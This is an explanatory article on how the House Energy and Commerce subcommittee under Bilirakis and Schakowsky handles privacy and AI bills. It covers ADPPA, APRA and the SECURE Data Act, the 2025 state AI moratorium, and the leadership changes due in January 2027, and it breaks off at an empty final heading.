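# Gus Bilirakis, Jan Schakowsky and the House Energy and Commerce Committee on AI, Privacy and State Laws

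## Who leads the subcommittee, and what can they decide about AI and privacy?

The US House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade considers bills on consumer privacy and many of those on artificial intelligence. Gus Bilirakis, a Republican from Florida, has chaired it since January 2023. Jan Schakowsky, a Democrat from Illinois, is its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Schakowsky chaired the subcommittee from 2019 to the end of 2022, and Bilirakis was ranking member for the last two of those years.

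The subcommittee is one of six under the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, whose chair outranks the subcommittee chairs. Three people have chaired the full committee since 2019. House Democrats unanimously elected Frank Pallone of New Jersey when they won the chamber in 2018, according to Next TV's *Pallone to Chair House Energy & Commerce Committee*. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from Washington State, took over in January 2023 and retired two years later. The Republican steering committee, which nominates members for committee posts, chose Brett Guthrie of Kentucky over Bob Latta of Ohio to succeed her, according to Axios' *Rep. Brett Guthrie wins Energy and Commerce gavel* (2024). Pallone has been the full committee's ranking member since 2023.

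| Congress | Subcommittee's name | Subcommittee chair | Subcommittee ranking member | Full-committee chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Consumer Protection and Commerce | Schakowsky (D) | McMorris Rodgers (R) | Pallone (D) |
| 2021–2022 | Consumer Protection and Commerce | Schakowsky (D) | Bilirakis (R) | Pallone (D) |
| 2023–2024 | Innovation, Data, and Commerce | Bilirakis (R) | Schakowsky (D) | McMorris Rodgers (R) |
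| 2025–2026 | Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade | Bilirakis (R) | Schakowsky (D) | Guthrie (R) |

McMorris Rodgers appears twice because she led the subcommittee's Republicans before she led the whole committee. KidzSearch's *List of United States House of Representatives committees* lists her as the first ranking member under Schakowsky.

### Three names, much the same jurisdiction

The subcommittee's names show fairly well what each majority wanted to discuss, but they are a poor guide to what the subcommittee can do. House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Announces Energy and Commerce Subcommittees* (2019) replaced "Digital Commerce" with "Consumer Protection" at the front of the name without changing the jurisdiction. Four years later, McMorris Rodgers dropped "Consumer Protection" from the name. The first hearing under the new name, "Innovation, Data, and Commerce", was to be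 about American technology leadership and competition with China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Leadership and Priorities for Republican-Led Energy and Commerce Committee* (2023).

The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025), in a resolution that Guthrie offered, gave the renamed subcommittee jurisdiction over consumer protection, consumer privacy and data security, product safety and liability, motor vehicle safety and the regulation of commercial practices. Nearly all of these areas were on Pallone's list in 2019. The newer list adds cybersecurity, a national semiconductor center and matters related to the Department of Commerce and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

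Both lists include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US enforcer of consumer protection and privacy law. This may be the most important item for AI, because the subcommittee drafts the statutes that the FTC enforces and can also push the agency to look into something new. *Schakowsky Reappointed Chair of Consumer Protection Subcommittee* (2021), published by Rep. Jan Schakowsky's office, lists among the successes of her first term an instruction to the FTC and the Department of Commerce to study emerging technologies, including AI.

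Neither list contains the words "artificial intelligence". AI bills reach the subcommittee as consumer protection or interstate commerce bills. Some may also fall under the Subcommittee on Communications and Technology, whose jurisdiction includes "technology generally", the privacy of communications, and the law that shields internet services from liability for what their users post. A bill about chatbots could plausibly go to either subcommittee.

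### Federal law, state law and who may sue

Two legal choices recur in bills before the subcommittee. One is whether the federal law should override state laws on the same subject (preemption). The other is whether to let individuals, and not only government agencies, sue companies that break the law (a private right of action).

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring a fitness app to ask its users before it sells their location, and one state already has a stricter law that also requires the app to delete the location after thirty days. If the federal law is a floor, states may require more than it does, so the deletion rule stands. If it is a ceiling, states may not require more, and the deletion rule no longer applies. Now suppose the app sells a user's location without asking her. If she has a private right of action, she can sue the company herself. Otherwise, she can complain to the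 FTC or her state's attorney general, who will decide whether to act.

The two choices are separate, so legislators can trade concessions on one for concessions on the other, as they did over the privacy bills of 2022 and 2024. The dispute over state AI laws is mainly about preemption.

### From a hearing to the House floor

Any House member can introduce a bill, and chairs sometimes release a discussion draft for comment before formal introduction. Under the *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025), a bill sent to the committee goes to a subcommittee within two weeks unless the full committee acts first or votes to keep it. If two subcommittees have jurisdiction over a bill, the full-committee chair decides whether they receive it at the same time or one after the other.

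After that, the committee doesn't have to act. *House Practice*, the chamber's procedural guide, explains that a committee may report a bill to the House unchanged, rewrite it entirely, report it unfavorably or never report it. Most bills don't get past this stage. A chair who dislikes a bill can usually stop it by leaving it off the agenda, which also avoids a recorded vote.

**Hearings.** A committee chair sets the agenda, calls hearings and picks the witnesses, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), which does research for Congress. A subcommittee chair does the same on a smaller scale, but Bilirakis needs Guthrie's approval to set a hearing or meeting date. The two announce hearings together, as they did in July 2026 for a set of consumer protection bills.

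The transcript of a hearing on 21 May 2025, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), illustrates the power to choose witnesses. Of the four witnesses, one came from the US Chamber of Commerce, one from the free-market R Street Institute and one from the venture capital firm General Catalyst. Only Amba Kak, of the AI Now Institute, spoke for an organization known for criticizing the large technology companies. A ranking member cannot change that balance much, but she gets five minutes for an opening statement, and questioning alternates between the parties. Schakowsky used part of her five minutes that day and gave the rest to Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who attacked the Republicans more sharply than Schakowsky had.

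A subcommittee markup is the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it forward. In principle they go through the bill section by section, but *The Committee Markup Process in the House* (Rybicki, 2022) describes two common shortcuts. Members agree to open the whole text to amendment at once, and on major bills someone begins by offering a complete replacement. The final text can therefore have little in common with the original bill, and much depends on which text the chair has chosen to start from.

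Republicans hold 14 of the subcommittee's 25 seats. If everyone attends and two Republicans join the Democrats in opposing a bill, it fails 13 to 12. The ranking member can offer amendments and, with the support of a fifth of those present, force a recorded vote. She cannot block anything unless some Republicans join her.

Schakowsky can get a good deal done when Bilirakis, the chair, agrees with her, and outside AI he often has. When he opened the May 2025 hearing, the first since she announced her retirement, he called her "a welcome partner" and praised their work on the FAIR Crash Tests Act, which concerns the safety of women in car crashes. He also credited their partnership for the TICKET Act, which strengthens consumer protection in ticket sales.

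**Full committee.** The full committee, which had 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats when it organized in January 2025, then repeats the process. It can also skip the subcommittee stage and mark up a bill only once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Markups*. This limits what a subcommittee chair can stop. For example, a week before the May 2025 hearing on AI regulation, the full committee had already approved the state AI moratorium, a proposal to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Trahan complained that Republicans had forced it through "in the middle of the night".

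As full-committee chair, Guthrie has other powers that no subcommittee chair shares. He directs the majority's staff, and under the House Energy and Commerce Committee's rules only he can issue subpoenas, so Bilirakis cannot compel an AI company to hand over documents unless Guthrie agrees. Guthrie must notify Pallone, the ranking member, before issuing a subpoena and should consult him 72 hours ahead where practicable, but he does not need Pallone's consent. Pallone's strongest procedural power is a modest one over the notice required for markups. Members must have a bill's text three days before a markup, or 24 hours before for a replacement text, and a chair can waive that rule only with the ranking member's agreement or a majority vote. As full-committee leaders, Guthrie and Pallone also sit and vote on every subcommittee.

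**House floor.** After the committee approves a bill, party leaders, above all the Speaker and the majority leader, decide whether it gets a place on the House's schedule. The committee chair consults them about timing and names the member who will manage the bill in debate, but he cannot make them bring it up. Trahan blames the leadership for the end of the 2024 privacy bill. She says technology companies lobbied against it and "the Republican Speaker and majority leader caved". That is an opponent's account, but McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the full committee at the time, sponsored the bill and still could not get it to a vote.

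Members can go around a committee and the House leadership with a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor if 218 members, a majority of the House, sign it. This seldom works because members of the majority party have to defy their own leaders in public to sign. A bill that passes the House still has to pass the Senate and get the president's signature.

### What changes on 3 January 2027

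Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control when the new Congress convenes on 3 January (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A week after the vote, K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) put their gain at 40 House seats or more, for a majority of at least 250 out of 435. Committee seats usually follow the balance of the chamber, so Democrats may well have a wider margin on the subcommittee than the three seats Republicans have now. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

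Schakowsky did not run for re-election and leaves the House that day. Bilirakis stays. He won on 3 November in a redrawn District 12, which takes in parts of Pasco and Hillsborough counties (Meszaros, 2026, *Pasco County election results*). He will be in the minority, though, and may not be ranking member. House Republicans have long limited their committee leaders to three consecutive terms, and Bilirakis has led his party on the subcommittee for three. If they hold him to that limit, he would need a waiver. K&L Gates expected the parties to settle waivers, among other questions, informally before January.

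Pallone is the expected chair of the full committee. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) called him its potential next chair in July, and by late November, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) described Democrats as preparing to take over the panel. His first stated priority on AI is regulating data centers. He told Siegel that he wants federal rules on their pollution, siting and effect on electricity bills, and threatened a national halt to their construction if he cannot get them. Hakeem Jeffries, then minority leader and now in line to be Speaker, said a halt was "not a position that I've articulated". Pallone will set the committee's agenda, but Jeffries will have more say over which bills reach the floor.

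The subcommittee's next chair is undecided. On its current roster, the Democrats listed after Schakowsky are Kathy Castor and Darren Soto, both of Florida, and then Trahan, but that order alone does not decide who chairs it. Castor has been the senior Democrat on the Energy subcommittee since January 2025, according to Portuondo's *Democrats unveil Energy and Commerce panel leaders* (2025), and she may prefer to chair that one. Senior Democrats on the full committee also get a say in which panel they lead, according to E&E News' *Big changes coming to Energy and Commerce next year*. Yvette Clarke of New York, who also sits on the subcommittee, ranks ahead of both Soto and Trahan on the full committee. Any contender first needs a seat on the committee in the new Congress. The committee's Democrats then vote, and if they follow the 2021 procedure described in House Energy and Commerce Democrats'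 *Pallone Announces Energy & Commerce Subcommittee Chairs and Democratic Roster* (2021), their choice goes to the party's steering committee and to all House Democrats for approval.

The subcommittee's remit could also change. Under the current rules, before choosing the chairs, the committee's majority members decide how many subcommittees to have and what each one covers. The new majority could give the panel a fourth name or move privacy or AI to another subcommittee.

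## Why did they support the same privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 but divide in 2026?

In the 2022 and 2024 privacy bills, Republicans accepted strict limits on the data companies could collect and a right for individuals to sue, in exchange for a federal law that would override most state privacy laws. The 2026 bill would override state laws more broadly and drop most of the protections Democrats had received. That is the main reason Bilirakis and Guthrie support it and Schakowsky and Pallone do not.

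The bills are the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) and the SECURE Data Act.

| | ADPPA (2022) | APRA (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Overrides state laws that its provisions cover, with a list of exceptions | Similar, but also overrides Illinois's biometric privacy law | Overrides any state law that "relates to" its provisions, with no exceptions |
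| Private right of action | Yes, with limits | Yes, with limits | None |
| Data minimization | Only data needed for the product or service, or for a listed purpose | Much the same | Only data needed for purposes the company has disclosed |
| Algorithms | Ban on discriminatory uses of data; large companies must assess their algorithms | Similar, plus an opt-out from some algorithmic decisions, until the June 2024 draft dropped these rules | Opt-out from some fully automated decisions |
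| Enforcement | FTC, state attorneys general, state privacy agencies and individuals | Same | FTC and state attorneys general, after 45 days' notice |

The bills' data minimization rules differ more than they appear to. Suppose a recipe app wants to collect its users' contact lists. Under ADPPA or APRA, the company would have to show that it needed the lists to provide recipes or for a purpose listed in the law, such as data security. Under the SECURE Data Act, it could write in its privacy notice that it uses contacts for marketing, and then collect whatever is relevant to marketing. Users could still opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data, but each would have to find out about the practice and object.

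### 2022: a bill that nearly everyone on the committee supported

Pallone introduced ADPPA in June 2022 with McMorris Rodgers, Schakowsky and Bilirakis, then the other leaders of the full committee and the subcommittee. According to Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, the bill came out of talks among the senior Democrat and Republican on the House committee and their counterparts on the Senate Commerce Committee. Three of the four agreed on a text, but Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, did not.

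The full committee approved the bill 53 to 2 on 20 July 2022. Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, both California Democrats, cast the two votes against it, so neither Guthrie nor any of the four sponsors opposed it.

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker and a Californian, never brought the bill to the floor. California's leaders objected that it would override parts of their state's privacy law, and Kerry says she yielded to them, although a coalition of 48 advocacy groups had urged her to hold a vote. He also says some influential California representatives told him they were willing to defy her if the vote came.

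### 2024: McMorris Rodgers tries again

In April 2024 McMorris Rodgers, by then chair of the full committee, and Cantwell released APRA, which kept most of ADPPA's structure. Bilirakis's subcommittee approved it on 23 May, and McMorris Rodgers scheduled a full-committee markup for 27 June.

She wanted a privacy law partly because of AI. In 2023, when Bilirakis's subcommittee held a hearing on data and AI, she argued that a national privacy standard should be the foundation for AI policy and come before rules specific to AI. Pallone took much the same view. The reasoning is that AI companies depend on personal data, so a limit on collecting it would bind them even if the law never mentioned AI. APRA would also have regulated some algorithms directly. Large companies would have had to assess the harm their algorithms might do, and people could have opted out of algorithmic decisions on matters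 such as housing or employment.

McMorris Rodgers took those provisions out of the June draft, along with a ban on using personal data to discriminate. Some Republicans had objected to the civil rights language. She lost the support of many advocacy groups and of Democrats by removing it, Kerry writes, and did not win over her own leaders. According to reports he cites, Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise had warned her not to take the bill to markup, and Guthrie opposed it too. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, objected to letting individuals sue. McMorris Rodgers cancelled the markup shortly before it was due to start, and the bill lapsed at the end of the year.

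In both 2022 and 2024, the leaders who stopped the bill belonged to the same party as the House chair pushing it. Guthrie reportedly opposed APRA, so he changed his mind less than the others did between 2024 and 2026. He wanted a narrower bill and could ask for one once he became committee chair.

### 2026: Republicans write their own

In February 2025, a month after becoming chair, Guthrie set up a privacy working group of nine Republicans, led by John Joyce of Pennsylvania. The group received more than 250 written responses and met with over 170 organizations, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committees on Energy and Commerce and Financial Services Introduce Pair of Privacy Bills*. Duball's *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation* reported that committee Democrats had no part in the drafting.

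This was a deliberate change of method. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) quotes Joyce as saying that his instructions included finding a text that "can earn consensus among committee Republicans". After what had happened to McMorris Rodgers, it made some sense to settle the Republican argument first, but doing so led Democrats to see the bill as a finished Republican product.

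The number of state privacy laws had also grown. When the committee approved ADPPA in 2022, only one state had a comprehensive privacy law in force, and by the spring of 2024 five did. By June 2026, 22 states had enacted one. These laws gave Republicans a ready-made model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* places the bill closest to the narrower state laws, such as those of Kentucky, Tennessee and Utah. The same growth made preemption harder for Democrats to accept, because more of their constituents now had state protections to lose.

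Neither Bilirakis nor Guthrie is a formal cosponsor of the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026) lists Joyce as sponsor and the other eight members of the working group as cosponsors at introduction. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) shows that two more Republicans, Neal Dunn and Laurel Lee of Florida, had joined by the end of August. But the committee's announcement presents Guthrie as introducing the bill with Joyce, and both chairs have publicly endorsed it. Guthrie can put the bill on the committee's agenda without being a cosponsor.

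The bill applies to a company that handles the data of more than 200,000 consumers a year and has at least $25 million in annual revenue. It also applies to a company that handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers and earns a quarter or more of its revenue from selling data. Neither count includes consumers whose data is used only to complete a payment. These thresholds are higher than those in any state law, but FPF points out that they count consumers nationwide, so a business operating in many states may reach them more easily.

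Consumers can see, correct, delete and transfer their data. They can opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling that leads to certain decisions about them. A company needs consent before it handles sensitive data, such as a health diagnosis or a precise location.

The opt-out from profiling is the closest the bill comes to a rule on AI. It covers only decisions to deny someone a health care service, a rental home or a job, and only if a company makes them "with no human review, involvement, oversight, or intervention" (U.S. House of Representatives, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026, version prepared for introduction). A company could presumably avoid it by having an employee look over the algorithm's recommendations. The bill also exempts job applicants' data, so it is unclear what the part about jobs would cover.

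Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the 2026 bill. Both would first have to tell the company what it did wrong and wait 45 days. If the company fixed the problem by then and promised in writing not to repeat it, the bill would treat the violation as never having happened. California's specialized privacy agency could have enforced ADPPA and APRA but could not enforce this bill. Individuals could not sue under the bill, which would also repeal the Video Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that lets them sue.

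Section 15 of the SECURE Data Act, a single sentence, bars states from keeping or enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". ADPPA and APRA would have overridden only state laws that their provisions *covered*, a narrower test, and they listed kinds of state law that would survive. In *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, cites a Congressional Research Service report on how the Supreme Court has read "related to" clauses and says the Court called them "deliberately expansive".

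It is unclear how much state law the clause would override. Pallone says it would invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, data breach notices, civil rights and children's safety online. Fitzgerald's list of laws at risk includes some on AI accountability, so a privacy bill could have part of the same effect as the state AI moratorium. FPF is more cautious. It expects that someone would have to challenge each state law in court, and that California's might partly survive because it protects employees' data, which the federal bill leaves out. Pallone's list is best read as the laws that companies could ask courts to strike down.

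### One face scan under three bills

If a Chicago shop's camera system turns a customer's face into a numerical template to recognize her next time, without asking her permission, she can sue the shop under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. She doesn't have to prove that she lost money. A court can award her $1,000 if the shop was negligent and $5,000 if it broke the law recklessly or on purpose.

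ADPPA would have left her case alone. Its list of surviving state laws included the Illinois act by name.

APRA would have overridden the Illinois act, but it would have replaced most of the protection she lost. Federal law would have required the shop to get her consent. If it had scanned her without consent, she could have sued under the federal act and recovered the sums that Illinois law provides. The state legislature would have lost the most, since it could no longer have strengthened the rules.

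Under the SECURE Data Act, she would probably have no case of her own:

1. The shop would argue that the Illinois act "relates to" the federal one, which also regulates biometric data. FPF lists the Illinois act among the laws that the clause could preempt. If a court agreed, her state lawsuit would be over.
2. The federal bill has no private right of action to replace it. She could only complain to the FTC or the Illinois attorney general.
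3. The shop may not have broken the federal rules anyway. The bill requires consent for biometric data, but the definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026) excludes photographs, video and "data generated therefrom". A face template made from a camera image seems to fall under that exclusion.
4. If the attorney general did find a violation, the shop would have 45 days to delete the template and promise to stop.

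The federal rules apply only to companies above the size thresholds, but Section 15 contains no such limit. Read literally, it would stop Illinois from enforcing its law even against a shop too small for the federal law to cover. A court might avoid that result, but Section 15 does not require it to.

Many businesses would welcome an end to the Illinois lawsuits. The act has led to expensive class actions, including one that Facebook settled for $650 million. In StateScoop's *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026), Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said companies ask why they should support a federal standard if laws like the Illinois one remain in force.

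### The hearing of 3 June 2026

Bilirakis's subcommittee held a hearing on the bill in June. He built his case around people whose states have no comprehensive privacy law. When Americans ask whether their data is protected, he said in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Bilirakis Delivers Opening Statement*, "the answer depends entirely on which state they're in". He called this unacceptable for them and for small businesses facing a "confusing patchwork" of state rules. He is plainly right about the first group, because people in the 28 states without such a law would gain rights they lack today and have been waiting for since at least 2022.

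Guthrie presented the bill as an extension of the law in his home state, Kentucky. A Republican legislature had passed that law and a Democratic governor had signed it, so he saw no reason the federal version could not also be bipartisan. He also said that the United States was competing with China to innovate, rather than with Europe to regulate, according to Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*.

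In her brief *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026), Schakowsky first complained about how Republicans had written the bill: "This time, Democrats were not included." She called the bill "extremist" and objected that it blocked stronger state laws and prevented consumers from suing large technology companies. She then gave the rest of her time to Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat.

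Schakowsky's own proposals have been stricter than any of these three bills. In January 2022 she and Eshoo introduced the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act, which would have prohibited most advertising targeted using personal data and let individuals sue over violations. Five months later she compromised by cosponsoring ADPPA, which allowed much of that advertising unless people opted out.

Pallone gave the fullest Democratic argument against the bill in House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone on Republicans' SECURE Data Act* (2026). He said its data minimization rule amounted to "notice-and-consent", because a company could do as it liked once it had disclosed its plans "in the fine print". Under the bill, he said, Maryland could no longer stop companies from selling residents' sensitive data, and Californians would lose the ability to delete their data from all data brokers in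 one step. He added that the bill would prevent states from ever responding to new privacy harms from AI. He still supports a national law that overrides state laws if it is stronger than the strongest of them.

Some evidence supports his complaint about data minimization. Connecticut adopted nearly the same rule, and Fitzgerald told the subcommittee that the state's attorney general, who enforces it, has called it an "exploitable standard". The attorney general recommended copying Maryland's rule instead. Maryland based that rule on ADPPA, which almost all of the committee's Republicans voted for in 2022. The bill that Republicans now support would override Maryland's rule.

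Three of the four witnesses came from business groups or a law firm. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, praised the bill for using the structure that 21 of the 22 state laws share. She warned that at least 30 amendments were making those laws less alike. Ashli Watts, who heads the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, said small businesses could not follow 50 sets of rules. She put the cost of fragmentation at up to $1 trillion, which matches a 2022 estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, for ten years in which all 50 states have their own laws. If the existing laws are as alike as Goodloe says, the real cost is probably much lower. Tyler Bridegan, a lawyer who used to enforce privacy law for Texas, noted that the bill resembled state laws and, in some respects, Europe's privacy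 regulation. The US Chamber of Commerce also backed the bill in *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

Fitzgerald was the only witness who opposed the bill. Her organization, EPIC, had supported ADPPA and APRA despite disliking their preemption of state laws, because it thought their rules were mostly stronger than the states'. She considered this bill worse than having no federal law. She also disputed that agreement among the states shows their model is a good one, since technology companies had drafted an early version and lobbied for it from state to state. She gave the example of Kentucky, where Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator, had proposed a stronger bill and publicly blamed the Kentucky Chamber, Watts's organization, for helping to block it.

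Two Republicans also had doubts. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to ask people before sharing their data, instead of leaving them to opt out. Cliff Bentz of Oregon questioned whether online consent means much, since he tends to scroll past the terms and click "yes", Roll Call reported.

### What has happened since

The bill has not moved. At the end of August, LegiScan still listed only one action, its referral in April to the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees. In late September, Zweifel-Keegan told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive privacy law passing before the end of the year was "vanishingly small" (*Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026). He cited the few days left on the calendar and the lack of any bipartisan bill with momentum. If this bill lapses on 3 January, its supporters will have to start again in the House that Democrats won in November.

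Guthrie and Pallone can still agree on narrower privacy questions. Nineteen days after the June hearing, they announced a deal on a children's online safety bill that reportedly sets a floor for state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). On general privacy, Pallone said at the hearing that a compromise like those of 2022 and 2024 "remains the only path forward".

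## Should Congress stop states from regulating AI?

In 2025 Bilirakis and Guthrie voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, and Schakowsky and Pallone voted no. All four say they want federal legislation on AI, but they disagree about whether Congress may override the states before writing its own rules, and about how strict those rules should be.

### The ten-year moratorium

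Guthrie put the state AI moratorium into his committee's part of a large tax and spending bill in May 2025. He said he wanted to "unleash" American innovation, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Considers 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Enforcement*. The Markup (2025) reported that he also wanted to resolve a patchwork of state rules. Under the committee's text, state and local governments could not enforce "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, even if it was already in force.

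The exceptions would have let states keep enforcing laws that apply to AI the same way they apply to everything else, such as a general ban on fraud, and laws whose main purpose is to make AI easier to deploy. Before the House vote, Republicans added an exception for provisions that carry criminal penalties. A state could therefore have prosecuted someone who cloned a voice to steal money, but it could not have fined a company for failing to tell callers that they were talking to a machine.

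Republicans used reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but is meant only for fiscal matters. They tied the moratorium to $500 million for AI in federal agencies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, argued that it would be "nonsensical" to spend that money while state laws interfered with its use. This justification was thin because the moratorium also covered private uses of AI unrelated to federal agencies.

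*US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that the full committee rejected an amendment to remove the moratorium. The committee then approved its part of the bill 30 to 24 on 14 May, and the House passed the whole bill 215 to 214 on 22 May. Bilirakis and Guthrie voted yes both times, and Schakowsky and Pallone voted no. McMorris Rodgers had left Congress in January. Since the bill also dealt with taxes and Medicaid, the House vote is weak evidence by itself of what any member thought of AI.

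In June Guthrie told Semafor that he expected the Senate to settle on "some kind of different timeframe" for the moratorium (Mueller, 2025, *Top Republican casts doubt on future of megabill's 10-year AI regulatory ban*). Two weeks later he still hoped the Senate would pass it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025). On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and the bill became law without it.

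### The hearing of 21 May 2025

Bilirakis's subcommittee held its hearing on AI regulation a week after the committee vote and a day before the House vote. He did not mention the moratorium in his opening statement. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, he made a general case for caution, saying that longstanding consumer protection laws already cover AI, that heavy regulation could stop "the next great American company", and that Europe has shown what to avoid. He added that China is close behind.

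Existing law already covers AI to a large extent. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute pointed to laws on civil rights and on unfair and deceptive practices. He also quoted the Democratic attorney general of Massachusetts as saying that the state's existing consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who opposed the moratorium, gave an example that supports Bilirakis. The FTC did not need a special AI law to punish the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for facial recognition that kept misidentifying customers.

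Kak's better argument was that general laws mostly let people seek a remedy after something has gone wrong, often through slow and expensive lawsuits. She described Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot, a harm no later judgment can repair. Laws written for AI can require a company to test a system or disclose its use beforehand.

Two days earlier, Guthrie had stood beside President Trump as he signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images posted without consent, including AI fakes. In a statement, Guthrie praised the law for filling "a gap that has been identified in existing law". According to Kak, about half of the AI bills proposed in the states concerned deepfakes, and states had acted well before Congress did.

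Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that new laws were unnecessary. When a Texas Democrat raised the secret use of facial recognition by police in New Orleans, Heather replied that a city ordinance already restricted it, so the problem was enforcement. But this example weakens his argument, because the ordinance was a local law aimed at the technology itself, the kind the moratorium could have prevented the city from enforcing.

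**Would state laws hurt start-ups?** Marc Bhargava of the venture capital firm General Catalyst said that a digital-asset company he founded had to follow different rules in different states and struggled to compete with a larger rival that could afford more lawyers. It is quite plausible that the same would happen in AI.

The evidence on the size of the problem was weaker. Republicans repeatedly cited more than 1,000 AI bills introduced that year, but most bills never become law. The Transparency Coalition, which supports AI regulation, counted nearly 600 draft bills in 45 states, according to The Markup. A lawyer told Privacy Daily that only Colorado had a broad AI law. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked Heather for data on what a patchwork of state laws would cost. Heather said it was too early to have good figures and instead offered an estimate of €330,000 for complying with one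 part of Europe's AI Act.

*Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*, a submission from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, answered the start-up argument by citing valuations of $300 billion for OpenAI, $61.5 billion for Anthropic and $14 billion for Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. It argued that the industry could not be growing like this if state rules were unmanageable. The valuations are decent evidence that state laws had not held back the industry as a whole, but they don't do much to answer Bhargava's concern about small companies that never get that far. Colorado's law, which worried businesses most, had also not yet taken effect.

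**Is Europe a warning?** Bilirakis said American companies had paid 83 percent of all fines under Europe's privacy law. That figure alone doesn't show unfair treatment, because American companies also hold much of the European market. Bhargava gave a more useful example, a clause in the AI Act that called for datasets to be "free of errors". He said he had probably never seen such a dataset in more than ten years in technology.

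Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat, argued that Europe's shortage of large technology companies had other causes, including its immigration and bankruptcy laws and its lower spending on research. Bhargava agreed that regulation was only one of many factors. Kak doubted that Europe was relevant at all. She thought Colorado's law, which requires disclosures and impact assessments in important decisions, had little in common with the European one.

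Heather said that Europe "would never allow its member states" to regulate AI separately, which may be the best argument for overriding state laws. But Europe replaced national rules with a common law. The moratorium would have set state rules aside for up to ten years without replacing them.

Schakowsky (2025), in *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky*, called the ban "a big handout to Big Tech" that would leave consumers "unprotected online". When she spoke at the hearing, she left out that phrase, called the ban's ten-year length "insane" and "reckless", and talked mainly about scams.

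Scams are a poor example for her because general fraud laws would have survived, which is why Obernolte told critics to "read the freaking bill." "Unprotected" was too strong, but people would still have lost a good deal of protection. Public Citizen listed laws in Utah on the design of mental health chatbots, in North Dakota on leaving health care decisions to doctors, and in Tennessee on cloning voices. It also listed a law in Kentucky, Guthrie's state, on transparency when state agencies use AI to make decisions. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, said 40 state attorneys general had written to object.

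The charge about Big Tech is harder to judge. Obernolte said that large companies can cope with a thousand state laws and that he wanted to protect "two innovators in a garage". Kak had argued earlier in the hearing that small AI companies depend on large ones for computing power and access to customers, and that many small businesses buy AI products and need protection from false claims about those products. Both can be right, since the moratorium would have spared both large and small developers, and the large ones have far more products in use.

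Pallone made the strongest objection, in a statement another Democrat read for him. Republicans were citing the report from Obernolte's task force to support the moratorium, but that report recommended studying preemption and said that any preemption of state AI laws should be precise in its definitions and scope. Pallone objected that the moratorium was extremely broad and that Republicans had "absolutely no national bill ready to go".

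Obernolte answered that the moratorium was meant to get such a bill written. He would have liked it to last "months, not years", but thought everyone needed a reason to negotiate. He had learned this from the privacy bills, where states that had already passed laws became the main opponents of a federal one. Because Congress had failed for years to pass a privacy law, Democrats expected it to fail on AI too, and companies that already had their moratorium would have had little reason to help.

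Schakowsky ended her questions by saying that Congress should put consumers first and discuss "smart regulation". "I couldn't agree more," Bilirakis said.

### Trump's order and the White House framework

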